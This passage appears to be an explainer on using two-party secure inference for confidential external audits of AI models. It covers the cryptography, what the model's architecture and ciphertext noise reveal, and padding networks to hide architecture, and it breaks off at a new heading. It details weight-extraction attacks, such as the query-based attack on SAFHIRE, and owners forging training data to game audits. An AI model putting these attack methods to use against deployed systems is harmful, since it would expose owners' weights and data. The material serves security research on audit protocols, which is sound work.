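# What two-party secure inference reveals about a model to the auditor who queries it

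## How an audit by two-party secure inference works

Two-party secure inference protocols are cryptographic protocols that let two parties run a machine-learning model together when neither will show the other what it holds. One party holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the other holds an input. They exchange messages until the party with the input has the model's output. The party with the weights sees neither the input nor the output. Cryptographers designed these protocols mainly for paid services, so that, for example, a hospital could have a company's model read a scan without uploading the scan. The protocols also suit audits, in which the *owner* is the company that holds the model and runs the server side of the protocol, and the *auditor* is the outsider who holds secret test inputs and runs the client side.

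### Why both sides keep secrets

An auditor hides test inputs from the model's owner, who could otherwise tune the model to them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model tuned this way to a student who gets a perfect exam score after peeking at the questions.

A model's audit score can differ widely from its behaviour on other data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest owner who knows the audit data. They forged training data so that a model honestly trained on it would do well on those particular examples. One attack produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The audits they attacked relied on zero-knowledge proofs, with which an owner proves a statement about a model without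 revealing the model. The proofs were sound, but the attacks worked because the owner had seen the audit data first. Luck and colleagues also doubt that an audit can be secure if it reuses test data that the owner has largely learned, so an auditor with an expensive test set has reason to keep it hidden even after the audit.

Test data can also leak without any dishonesty. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had passed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to closed models by testing those models through their ordinary interfaces. Data protection law may also forbid the auditor to hand over some test data. Fairness audits, for example, need records of people's race or gender, and *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for such audits.

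Owners hide frontier models' weights partly because the weights represent a very large investment and partly because, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, they may carry capabilities that others could misuse. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Pentyala and colleagues add that models memorise some of their training examples, so a company that discloses its weights may also disclose other people's data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the conflict between the two sides' needs the "mutual privacy problem".

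One solution is to use a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Both sides send their secrets into the enclave, which runs the test and releases the result. Trask and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, and unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Their guarantee holds as long as the chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude. In the pilot, the auditor had to take slightly more on trust, because Google's own services verified the enclave and some of Google's code could not be inspected. Two-party secure inference needs no trusted chip. Its secrecy depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, but it is slower.

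### Two models to test

This section uses two examples of models that an auditor might want to examine. The first is a 32-layer image classifier that sorts pictures into 100 classes. For each picture it produces 100 logits, which are the raw scores for each class before they become probabilities.

The second is a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a hidden width of 4,096, which is the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. The last layer uses a 32,000 × 4,096 table of weights, about 131 million in all, to turn that vector into 32,000 logits, one score for each token that could come next. Llama-2-7B, an open model that Rajore and colleagues ran under secure computation, has these dimensions.

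All of this describes the models' architecture, which is the number, order, types and sizes of the layers, but not their weights. In most two-party protocols both sides know the architecture from the start, because they must carry out the right step together at every layer.

### One query, layer by layer

A layered network combines linear and non-linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant, *y* = *Wx* + *b*. A non-linear layer applies a function that cannot be written in this form. The most common example in image models is ReLU(*y*) = max(0, *y*), which replaces every negative number with zero. The two kinds of layer call for different cryptographic techniques, so many protocols switch techniques each time the network passes from one kind to the other.

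The tools all use additive sharing, which splits a secret value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, one held by each party. Suppose that all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours, and that the auditor's secret input is 7. The auditor draws a random number, 62, keeps it, and sends the owner 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps around to 7. The owner cannot infer the input from the 45, because every possible input has one draw that would have produced 45, and all draws were equally likely. Real protocols wrap around at a much larger number, usually a power of two, and first convert the fractions inside a model to whole numbers.

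Two parties can add shared numbers, or multiply them by a number they both know, without communicating. If each triples its own share of 7, they get 186 and 135, which wrap around to 86 and 35. These add up to 121, which wraps around to 21, or 3 × 7. In an audit, though, only the owner is allowed to know that the weight is 3, so the auditor cannot triple its share.

Homomorphic encryption gets around this. With it, someone who lacks the key can still compute on encrypted numbers, and whoever has the key decrypts the correct result. Mann, Weinert and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, date the idea to the late 1970s and the first scheme for arbitrary computations to 2009. A linear layer only needs additions and multiplications by numbers that the owner knows, so cheaper schemes with a limited range of operations are enough:

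1. The auditor encrypts 62 and sends the ciphertext to the owner.
2. The owner multiplies it by 3 inside the encryption, which gives an encrypted 86, subtracts a random mask of 50, and sends the result back.
3. The auditor decrypts it and finds 36. This is the auditor's new share.
4. The owner triples its own share of 45, which gives 35 after wrapping, adds the mask of 50 back, and now holds 85.

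The new shares are 36 and 85, which add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100. The auditor has not seen the weight, and the owner has not seen the input. A real layer uses long lists of numbers instead of single numbers, and the owner also adds the constant *b* to its own share, but the steps are otherwise the same.

Other protocols keep everything in shares and use Beaver triples. Before the audit, the parties prepare shares of three numbers, the third of which is the product of the other two, say 5, 4 and 20. Neither party knows the numbers. To multiply a shared weight of 3 by a shared input of 7, they reveal only the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 7 − 4 = 3, which look random because the 5 and the 4 are random. Each party then uses these differences to compute, on its own, a share of 20 + (−2 × 4) + (3 × 5) + (−2 × 3) = 21. They must then discard the triple, because using it again would expose the difference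 between two secrets.

ReLU is harder because it depends on the sign of the number, which can't be determined from one share. (In arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the numbers 50 to 99 can stand for −50 to −1.) Many protocols handle ReLU with a garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. The parties write the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. One of them, say the owner, picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's table so that one key from each incoming wire unlocks exactly one key for the outgoing wire. The auditor works through the circuit gate by gate, holding one key per wire without knowing which bit it represents.

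To start, the auditor needs the keys that match the bits of its own share, 36, without revealing those bits to the owner. It gets them through oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two values and the receiver picks one. The receiver learns nothing about the other value, and the sender doesn't learn which one was picked. For each bit, the owner offers both keys and the auditor takes the one that matches its bit.

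Inside the circuit, the gates add 36 and 85 to get 121, which wraps around to 21. They then check the sign, apply ReLU and subtract a fresh random number that the owner supplies, say 70. The auditor receives 21 − 70 = −49, which wraps around to 51, and the owner keeps the 70.

| Stage | Auditor's share | Owner's share | Value they add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| After the linear layer | 36 | 85 | 21 |
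| After ReLU | 51 | 70 | 21 |

Some protocols skip the garbled circuit and build the comparison from oblivious transfers alone. For example, a gate may compute the AND of two bits, each split into two shares, one held by each party. The auditor's two shares have four possible combinations. The owner computes the correct result for each combination, masks all four results with the same random bit, and offers them by oblivious transfer. The auditor takes the result that matches its shares. This masked result and the random bit are the two shares of the answer, which the parties can use in the next gate.

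The parties continue this way through every layer of the classifier, and neither sees any value between layers in the clear. After the last layer, the owner sends the auditor its shares of the output, and the auditor adds them to its own to get the 100 logits. The parties can instead agree to run one more protected non-linear step, so that the auditor receives only the winning class. The owner normally learns nothing about the result.

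A language model takes more work because the parties must go through the whole network for every token it generates, and its non-linear steps, such as the softmax that turns scores into proportions, are more complicated than ReLU. On ordinary hardware the large multiplications take most of the time, but under cryptographic protection the non-linear steps do, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems for running such models privately. The review lists 832 seconds for a single token from a model of about 7 billion parameters with BumbleBee, a two-party system that combines homomorphic encryption with shares. The largest model in the review to run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, while production models have passed a trillion.

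Many systems gain speed by approximating or modifying the model, so an auditor who uses one may be testing a slightly different model from the one the public uses. Of the 62 systems, Das and colleagues class 40 as approximate, meaning for instance that they replace a non-linear step with a polynomial close to it. Another 14 modify the model itself, and only 7 compute it exactly. The two sides would do well to compare the protected and ordinary versions first, on inputs that neither minds sharing.

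### What the security definition covers

It is hard to define what it means for the auditor to learn nothing more than it should, because the auditor may already know a good deal about the model, which no protocol can undo. Cryptographers define it by simulation, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains at length. A protocol is secure if the auditor could have produced everything it saw during the protocol without the owner's help, using only what it was entitled to know.

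In symbols, let *A* be the architecture, *f* the model that results when the owner's weights fill that architecture, and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ the auditor's test inputs. The auditor's *view* consists of these inputs, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. The protocol keeps the weights secret from an auditor who follows the rules if there is an efficient algorithm *S*, the simulator, such that

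*S*(*A*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)) ≈ view(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Here ≈ means that no efficient test *D* can tell the two sides apart. The probabilities that *D* outputs 1 on the simulated view and on the real view may differ only by a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than 1/*p*(*k*) for every polynomial *p* as the security parameter *k* (roughly, the length of the keys) grows. Since *S* does not receive the weights and the auditor already has the test inputs, everything the auditor can gain from the protocol follows from *A* and the outputs *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ). These make up the permitted disclosure. To protect the auditor, the definition also requires that a second simulator be able to produce the owner's view without the test inputs.

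The small example shows how a simulator does this without using the weight, which is 3. Suppose the tiny network ends after the ReLU, so its output is 21. In the real run the auditor decrypted 36 after the linear layer, but the owner's random mask made every number from 0 to 99 equally likely there, so the simulator can draw one at random. It also draws the auditor's last share at random. If it draws 51, the owner's final message has to be 21 − 51 = −30, which wraps around to 70, the number the owner sent in the real run. The simulator replaces the garbled circuit with a fake one that produces the chosen result.

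The auditor can still work out that the weight is 3, because it put in 7, got 21, and knows from the architecture that the network multiplies its input by one weight and applies ReLU. The protocol fully met its definition, but the auditor has learned the owner's only secret. The definition limits only what the messages reveal beyond *A* and the outputs, not what an auditor can deduce from *A* and the outputs themselves.

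Extracting a real model takes more than one division, but the difference is one of degree. Mann and colleagues note that a client with enough queries may be able to recover a model's parameters or find out whether a particular example was in the training data. They add that any service that returns a model's outputs carries these risks, however well it protects the computation. The first risk is called model extraction, which means recovering the weights or building a working copy from the model's answers. Most research on secure inference does not address the problem. Mann and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries and the information each one returns, but these remedies lie outside the cryptography, and the owner and the auditor have to negotiate them.

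The definition also depends on how the auditor behaves. A *semi-honest* auditor follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. Lindell calls this a very weak adversary model. An auditor that merely chooses its "random" numbers non-randomly falls outside the model, and for some natural protocols this destroys security completely. Lindell thinks the model can suffice when the parties essentially trust each other and only want to ensure that no record of their data turns up elsewhere. This is true of some audits, but an owner can hardly count on it with every auditor.

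A *malicious* auditor may send any message, whether or not the protocol allows it. Security against such an auditor needs a different definition, because the auditor can replace its supposed input with another, so it is not obvious which output it was entitled to. The simulator has to determine from the auditor's messages which input it effectively used. Protocols that meet this standard need more computation and communication, and few systems for language models attempt it. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, they count 55 as secure against semi-honest parties and 4 as secure against malicious ones, with 3 unclear. In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed that a malicious client can completely break the security of semi-honest protocols.

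An owner can also cheat by entering the weights of a better-behaved model than the one it sells, and a semi-honest protocol doesn't prevent this. Luck and colleagues describe the standard countermeasure, a cryptographic commitment. The owner publishes a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but matches only one set of them. It must later prove, without revealing the weights, that each output came from that set. An auditor who wants to certify a model for public use needs the commitment and these proofs in addition to secure inference.

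## What the protocol itself tells the auditor

The outputs the auditor is permitted to see depend on the queries, but the auditor learns the architecture before sending the first one. "Architecture" covers more than the word suggests, so an owner should review each item it includes before signing.

### The disclosure list

Designers of secure inference protocols usually state what they treat as public in a sentence or two of their threat model, the passage that sets out who might attack and what they already know. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Falcon*, a method for speeding up encrypted image networks, list the number of layers and the type, dimensions and bit width of each. Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, add the field size, which is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, and the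 mean and standard deviation of the training set. Together with a few items that follow from how the protocols run, the list looks like this:

- the number of layers and their order
- the type of each layer, such as fully connected, convolution (a small filter that slides across an image), pooling or attention
- the dimensions of each layer, which for a convolution means the height, width and number of channels of its input and output, the size of the filter, and how far the filter moves at each step
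- the activation function after each layer and, where a polynomial replaces it, the degree and coefficients of that polynomial
- the number of bits in each value, how many of them hold the fraction, and the field size
- the settings of the encryption scheme
- sometimes, the constants that bring inputs to a standard scale, which the owner computed from the training data

The auditor needs all this because it runs half of every layer. In the 32-layer classifier, it has to encrypt its shares of the picture in a pattern that fits the first convolution, and the pattern depends on the size of the picture and the filter. It then needs to know how many numbers will come back, how many bits each one has, and whether to put them through a ReLU or a pooling step. If the auditor ran a ReLU while the owner ran a pooling step, their shares would add up to nonsense. The scaling constants are on the list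 for a similar reason. Image models usually expect pixel values with the training set's mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation, and only the auditor can do this to a picture that only the auditor may see. (The owner can often avoid disclosing these constants by folding them into the first layer's weights.)

In *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025), the disclosure comes in two files that the client downloads before the first query, a configuration and a program. The configuration gives the encryption settings and the bit width, which is 37 in the example. The program lists the steps in order, starting with an encrypted convolution, a ReLU and another encrypted convolution, and ending with the step that picks the predicted class. The owner's copy of the program is almost the same, but it loads the weights where the client's copy has a blank. The client also has to prepare Beaver triples,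 and the architecture determines how many. SqueezeNet, a fairly small image classifier, needs about 340 million per query.

### What the auditor could work out from the traffic

The auditor would see its own network traffic, which closely follows the model's architecture, even if the owner supplied a sealed program that ran the auditor's half of the protocol without displaying the list.

When a linear layer runs under homomorphic encryption, the size of the server's reply can reveal how many outputs the layer has. Many schemes pack a batch of *N* numbers into one ciphertext, with *q* bits for each number. Xu and colleagues calculate the traffic for Cheetah, a widely used hybrid protocol. The client sends *N* × *q* bits per ciphertext, and the server replies with (*N* + *n*) × *q* bits, where *n* is the number of output values in that ciphertext. The reply varies with *n* because the server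 saves bandwidth by returning only the useful part of its result. A full-length reply would give the auditor only a range for the layer's size. The auditor knows *N* and *q* because it generated the keys, so it can work out *n*. If *N* is 4,096 and the reply has room for 5,120 numbers, the layer must have produced 5,120 − 4,096 = 1,024 outputs. These could be 16 channels of 8 × 8 values or 4 channels of 16 × 16, but the auditor can usually tell which from the neighbouring layers and common design practice.

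An auditor can also learn about a model's layers by counting rounds of communication. Diaa and colleagues counted nine rounds for every ReLU layer in CrypTen, a library for secure machine learning, at 64-bit precision. If a ReLU follows each of the classifier's first 31 layers, the ReLUs alone take 279 rounds. A degree-four polynomial in place of a ReLU takes two rounds in the same library, so the auditor can tell which layers have a ReLU and which have the polynomial. Fang, Zheng and Gu note in *CRISP* that when a protocol uses garbled circuits, the client can easily tell a garbled-circuit step from a linear one and so always knows which layer is running.

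Padding every message to the same length would blur these signals, but the owner would pay for it in traffic at every layer.

### How the protocol families compare

How much an owner must disclose depends mainly on whether the parties exchange messages after every layer. Mann and colleagues call protocols interactive if the parties do this, and non-interactive if they communicate only at the start and the end. Fewer messages generally mean less disclosure, except with garbled circuits. A single garbled circuit can cover the whole network in a fixed number of rounds, but both parties must know the circuit's structure.

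The table compares the families. The traffic column uses Balla's estimates for multiplying a vector by an *N* × *N* matrix of weights, where λ is the length of the cryptographic keys, typically 128 bits.

| Family | Rounds | Traffic for one linear layer | Architecture disclosed to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits for the whole network | Fixed | Grows with λ*N*² | All of it, including bit widths |
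| Secret sharing throughout | Grow with the number of layers | Grows with *N*² | All of it, including the field size |
| Hybrid: homomorphic encryption for linear layers, another method for the rest | Grow with the number of layers | Grows with *N* | All of it, plus the encryption settings |
| Homomorphic encryption throughout | One exchange | None between layers; only the network's input and output travel | Little: input and output sizes, and hints from the encryption settings |

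Only the last family can keep the architecture from the auditor, but it limits the operations the model can use. Most of these schemes offer only addition and multiplication, so the owner has to replace ReLU with a polynomial or some other substitute. CryptoNets, an early system of this kind, used squaring in a five-layer network. The encryption settings can also reveal roughly how deep the network can be. Noise builds up in a ciphertext with each operation, and many systems avoid the slow step that resets it by using settings just large enough for the planned computation. The auditor knows these settings because it uses them to encrypt its queries.

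Bit widths can be informative in any family of protocols. *XONN* (2019) presents a garbled-circuit protocol for networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. An auditor of such a network knows from the start that each weight holds one bit. That leaves far fewer candidates for the weights than 37-bit weights would, though it doesn't reveal the value of any of them.

Protocols for transformers, the networks behind language models, have mostly kept the hybrid design. Balla notes that Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee, three of the better-known ones, build steps such as softmax and attention from modules of the earlier image protocols. Because they reuse those modules, their layer order is public too. Fang and colleagues, who presented their protocol in February 2026, still assume that both parties know the architecture. For a language model, that would include the number of transformer blocks and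 attention heads, the hidden width, the width of the feed-forward layers and the vocabulary size. These protocols also approximate curved functions in pieces, and the auditor needs to know the number of pieces because each one adds secure comparisons.

An auditor can calculate the model's number of weights from these few numbers. If the example language model has 32 blocks and a feed-forward width of 11,008, as Llama-2-7B does, each block has four 4,096 × 4,096 tables for attention, with about 67 million weights in total, and three 4,096 × 11,008 tables for the feed-forward part, with about 135 million. The 32 blocks together have 6.48 billion weights. The tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits add 131 million each, for a total of about 6.74 billion. Llama's developer publishes this figure, but if an owner kept its model's size secret, the auditor would learn it on the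 first day of the audit.

Some large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. *CipherGenome* (2026) mentions two recent protocols, CryptoMoE and SecMoE, that extend two-party inference to such models while keeping the weights private. An owner considering either protocol should ask whether the number and size of the experts are public, and whether the auditor can see which experts handle its tokens. The second matters more, because the choice of experts depends on the weights and changes with every query.

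### What the list can reveal about the training data

An architecture carries little information about the training data if an engineer chose it by hand, but more if software used the data to choose it.

Delphi, a hybrid protocol from 2020, is designed to let the client learn only the model's architecture and the inference result. It replaces some of the ReLUs with squaring, which is much faster under secret sharing. Squaring every value would hurt accuracy, so a program called the planner tries different combinations on the training data and picks one that is both fast and accurate. The client sees which function each layer uses, and that choice depends on the training data.

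The leak has a simple upper bound. The planner makes one choice between two options for each layer, so a network with 32 layers has 2³² possible plans, about 4.3 billion. Let *D* be the training data and *P* the plan. The information that *P* carries about *D* cannot exceed the information in *P* itself:

*I*(*D*; *P*) ≤ *H*(*P*) ≤ log₂ 2³² = 32 bits

For the example classifier, the bound is 31 bits if no activation function follows the last layer, as is usual. Thirty-two bits take up as much space as four letters of plain text. In the worst case, they could encode the answers to 32 yes-or-no questions about the data, including whether a particular person's record is in it. But the planner selects for speed and accuracy, so the plan mostly reflects which layers tolerate squaring.

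But the bound covers only one plan. An owner who reruns the planner on new data for each of ten model versions discloses up to 320 bits. The bound also assumes that the data influenced nothing else on the list, which is not true of every system. Mann and colleagues describe how XONN removes neurons one at a time for as long as accuracy stays above a limit, so the final layer sizes depend on the data too. If each of 32 layers could end up with any of 1,024 sizes, the sizes could carry up to 10 bits per layer, or 320 bits in all. *XONN* criticises an older system, DeepSecure, for preprocessing that reveals some information about the network's parameters and the structure of the data.

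The scaling constants come directly from the training data, and by the same measure they can carry more than Delphi's plan. A colour picture has three channels, each with a mean and a standard deviation, so the constants are six 32-bit numbers, or 192 bits. Averages over many thousands of pictures reveal very little about any one of them, so a single set of constants is usually harmless, but two sets may not be. Suppose a channel's mean was 0.500 over 9,000 pictures and became 0.510 after the owner added 1,000 more. The new pictures then have a mean of (0.510 × 10,000 − 0.500 × 9,000) / 1,000 = 0.6. The smaller the added batch, the closer this comes to describing individual pictures. An owner who expects repeat audits could keep the old constants or use rounded ones.

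### Noise in the returned ciphertexts

The protocol's security definition allows everything listed so far, but homomorphic encryption can also leak information that the definition forbids.

Today's schemes add a small random number, called the noise, to whatever they encrypt, and their security depends on it. Decryption removes the noise by rounding. Computing on a ciphertext changes the noise as well as the value, and the person with the key can look at the noise before rounding it away.

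The small example with a secret weight of 3 shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that the scheme stores every value multiplied by 1,000, to leave room for noise in the last three digits, and that everything now wraps around at 100,000. The auditor encrypts its share of 62 with a noise of 7, which makes 62,007. The owner triples this inside the encryption and gets 186,021, which wraps around to 86,021. It then subtracts its mask of 50, stored as 50,000, which hides the value but doesn't change the last three digits, and returns 36,021. The auditor rounds this to 36, as it should. But it also sees that the last three digits are 021, and it knows that its own noise was 7, so it can divide 21 by 7 to get the weight, 3.

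A real reply mixes many weights with many noise terms. The auditor drew those terms itself, however, so in a simple scheme each reply still gives it linear equations in the weights. An auditor can do this while following the protocol to the letter. Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, give the corresponding formula for multiplying two encrypted values in CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that is popular in machine learning. If the values are *m*₀ and *m*₁ and their errors are *e*₀ and *e*₁, the error of the product is

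*m*₀*e*₁ + *m*₁*e*₀ + *e*₀*e*₁ + *e*ₘᵤₗₜ

where the last term depends on the scheme's settings and the two ciphertexts. The values themselves appear in the error. Kluczniak and Santato warn that, without further protection, the ciphertexts a server returns may completely leak its computation. *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018) suggests a cruder use of the noise: a client could estimate the number of layers from how much of it has built up. This would defeat the main advantage of running everything under homomorphic encryption.

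The missing property is circuit privacy, which means that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except the value it decrypts to. The simulation proof for a hybrid protocol needs this property because the simulator has to produce a convincing ciphertext, including its noise, without the weights.

The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the owner adds a large random number to the noise before returning the ciphertext. In the example, the owner might draw a whole number from −400 to 400. If it draws 193, the reply becomes 36,214, which still rounds to 36. The noise in the reply can now be anything from −379 to 421 if the weight is 3, and anything from −372 to 428 if the weight is 4. For either weight, only 7 of the 801 possible values rule out the other, so a single reply reveals the weight less than 1% of the time. Over 300 such replies, though, the auditor has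 a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one of those values.

The flood therefore has to be far larger than the noise it covers. Kluczniak and Santato prove for CKKS that it must grow exponentially with the security parameter, and that a smaller flood allows an efficient attack with a real chance of success. To make room for the flood, the whole scheme has to work with larger numbers. Gazelle, an earlier hybrid protocol, was published with two ways of achieving circuit privacy, but its software includes neither. *XONN* estimates that with flooding, Gazelle's numbers would have to grow from 60 to 180 bits and its homomorphic encryption would run 3 to 3.6 times slower, raising the total time for one small colour picture from 12.9 seconds to about 16. XONN was a competitor of Gazelle, but its estimate relies on a breakdown of running time that Gazelle's designers supplied.

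Gazelle's other method was to decrypt jointly, which takes extra rounds but keeps the raw noise from the auditor. Particular schemes allow methods with less overhead. *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost for Free* shows that a variant of one scheme, GSW, achieves circuit privacy for a limited class of computations with only a little added noise. Costache, Nürnberger and Silde (2023) show that another, BGV, achieves it against semi-honest parties without flooding, and they extend the result to malicious parties. An owner should find out which method the audit software runs, because Gazelle's published timings left out protections that its paper described.

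### Measured leaks

Published experiments that recover a model's weights from ciphertext noise alone in a two-party protocol are hard to find. Two results from autumn 2026 come close in different ways.

*HE-OFT* (2026) describes a system in which several parties fine-tune a model together under CKKS and jointly hold the decryption key. The scheme it builds on calls for masking noise 2^(λ/2) times as large as the noise in the ciphertext, or about 1.8 × 10^19 times at the usual λ of 128. The implementation uses only eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, a value taken from the software library's tests, although the ciphertexts it has to protect are several orders of magnitude noisier than fresh ones. By the paper's analysis, when ten parties take part in decryption, an attacker could average out the masking noise with about 500,000 repeated queries and then recover the key. The system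 is expected to allow about that many queries. The attacker would get a shared key rather than an owner's weights, but an audit could be exposed in a similar way if its developers copied a test setting into a real system.

*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) introduced SAFHIRE, a system that, to save time, lets the client decrypt the output of every linear layer, apply the ReLU itself, and send the result back encrypted. The server shuffles the order of each layer's outputs to hide its weights, and SAFHIRE's designers hoped that the encryption noise would help. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, recovered the weights from the decrypted values rather than from the noise.

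The attack takes *d* + 1 queries for a layer with *d* inputs. First the client sends all zeros. The layer computes *Wx* + *b*, so the reply contains the constants *b* in shuffled order. Then the client sends a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, which returns one column of the weight table with the constants added, again shuffled. The client repeats this for every position. Rounding removes the noise, because correct decryption requires the noise to be less than half the gap between neighbouring values. Kim and Lee ran the attack on all 21 linear layers of a 20-layer image network with 270,000 parameters. They recovered the sorted contents of every column without error, using 5,712 queries. For layers after the first, they had to send made-up values in place of the correct ReLU results, and SAFHIRE does not check whether those results are correct.

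The attack does not work against a standard hybrid protocol, in which a random mask covers every value between layers, but it shows why an owner should not rely on noise instead of a mask. Flooding hides what the noise would reveal, but it has to leave the decrypted value intact, so it cannot hide anything in that value. SAFHIRE's designers acknowledge that extra noise would provide a formal guarantee but reduce accuracy. Kim and Lee found no level of noise that stopped their attack and still left a useful model.

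### How much the architecture is worth

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *C2PI* that owners typically treat carefully designed architectures as intellectual property, and they criticize existing two-party systems for leaking the whole architecture to the client. Their system hides the later layers in exchange for a weaker privacy guarantee for the client's input.

How much an owner loses by revealing the architecture depends on the model. If the 32-layer classifier follows a textbook design, the auditor learns only which design it is. A company with an unpublished language model could lose more, because competitors could use the layer sizes to estimate what the model cost to train and what each query costs to run. They could also copy a design that took many expensive experiments to find. However, an auditor can learn some of this without the protocol, since full logits can reveal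 the hidden width.

Knowing the architecture also makes other leaks easier to exploit. Fang and colleagues found that SIMC, a protocol meant to withstand malicious clients, could expose the inputs and outputs of its non-linear layers if combined with reusable garbled circuits. Because the client knows which layer is running, it can match each layer's inputs to its outputs and find the weights by ordinary linear regression. The architecture alone would not reveal the weights, but without it the client would first have to work out which inputs and outputs belonged together. In a test on one layer of a seven-layer network, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001.

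Auditors may want to know the architecture even when a protocol could hide it. An auditor who doesn't know the expected input size or scaling may feed the model badly prepared pictures and blame the model for the errors. If the system approximates some activation functions, knowing which ones helps the auditor judge how far the results apply to the public version. The auditor can also use the architecture as a rough check on the owner's honesty. If the company's documentation describes 32 layers and the protocol runs 20, the auditor has the wrong model. This check does not catch an owner who changes only the weights.

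For most owners, the architecture is probably the smaller part of what they reveal. It amounts to perhaps a page of numbers, and further queries add nothing to it, whereas the auditor can learn more about the weights from each new output. The auditor is also a known organisation that can sign a confidentiality agreement, and such agreements already cover design details of this kind. That is less reassuring for an owner whose main advantage is an unusual design, particularly if the auditor also works for its competitors.

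## Hiding the architecture from the auditor

The owner can hide much of a model's architecture, but low-overhead methods still let the auditor estimate the model's size fairly well. More thorough methods are either very slow or require the auditor to give up some of its own secrecy.

Some hybrid protocols hide a few items on the usual disclosure list without extra work. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) hides the filter sizes and strides of the convolutions, and also which layers are convolutions and which are fully connected. The owner computes these layers alone, on encrypted numbers, so the auditor sees only how many numbers go into each layer and how many come out. The homomorphic version of *CrypTFlow2* (2020) hides the same details, but protocols that use oblivious transfer for the linear layers hide less. In all of them the auditor still learns the number of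 layers and the size of each.

### Padding the network

The owner can hide those numbers by adding dummy parts that don't affect the output. *PINFER* (2019) mentions this remedy for a simple protocol in which the server sends one ciphertext for every neuron in a layer and the client sends the same number back. A neuron is one of the layer's outputs, together with the weights that produce it. The client can count the neurons by counting the ciphertexts, so adding dummy neurons or layers makes the count too high.

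A dummy neuron works like any other, except that the next layer multiplies its output by zero. Suppose a layer has two real neurons that output 5 and 2, and the next layer combines them with weights of 4 and 1 to get 22. If the owner adds a dummy that outputs 9 and gives it a weight of 0, the result is still 4 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 9 = 22. *PolyDNN* (2021) recommends zeroing these outgoing weights instead of the dummy's incoming ones, because some activation functions give a nonzero output for an input of zero, as the sigmoid does when it turns 0 into 0.5. In a standard hybrid protocol, random masks cover both real and dummy values, so the auditor can't tell them apart.

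The owner can hide the model's depth by adding pass-through layers, which return their input unchanged. In such a layer, the weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the constants are zero. The ReLU that follows changes nothing, because the previous ReLU has already removed all negative numbers. This is even easier in a transformer, where each part of a block adds its result to its input, so a block whose output weights are all zero leaves the input as it was.

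Padding can be expensive even in a small network. A fully connected layer with *n*ᵢ inputs and *n*ₒ outputs takes *n*ᵢ × *n*ₒ multiplications. A network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 48, 20 and 12 neurons, and 10 outputs therefore takes

64 × 48 + 48 × 20 + 20 × 12 + 12 × 10 = 4,392

multiplications. If the owner pads every hidden layer to 64 neurons, the network takes

64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 12,928

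and each pass-through layer adds another 4,096.

| Version | Hidden layers | Multiplications | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48, 20, 12 | 4,392 | 80 |
| Padded to one width | 64, 64, 64 | 12,928 | 192 |
| With two pass-through layers | 64, 64, 64, 64, 64 | 21,120 | 320 |

An auditor who runs the last version learns that the network has at most five hidden layers with at most 64 neurons each. Padding the network to that size requires nearly five times as many multiplications and four times as many ReLUs. The owner could skip the multiplications by zero, but it would then answer faster on heavily padded layers, and the auditor could detect this by timing the replies. The owner can't skip the dummy ReLUs, because both parties take part in computing them.

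Image networks take more computation to pad because their layers differ in shape as well as size. A convolution with *f* by *f* filters, *c*ᵢ input channels and *c*ₒ output channels of *w* by *h* values takes *w* × *h* × *c*ₒ × *f*² × *c*ᵢ multiplications. The 32-layer classifier might have 64 channels of 32 × 32 values near the start and 512 channels of 4 × 4 values near the end. With 3 × 3 filters and equal numbers of input and output channels, each of these layers takes 37.7 million multiplications. A common shape that fits both, 512 channels of 32 × 32, takes 2.4 billion, or 64 times as many. An owner would do better to pad only within groups of similar layers. In a protocol like Gazelle, which reveals the total number of values in a layer but not their arrangement, it should be enough to pad the late layer from 8,192 values to the early layer's 65,536.

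### Making the architecture a secret input

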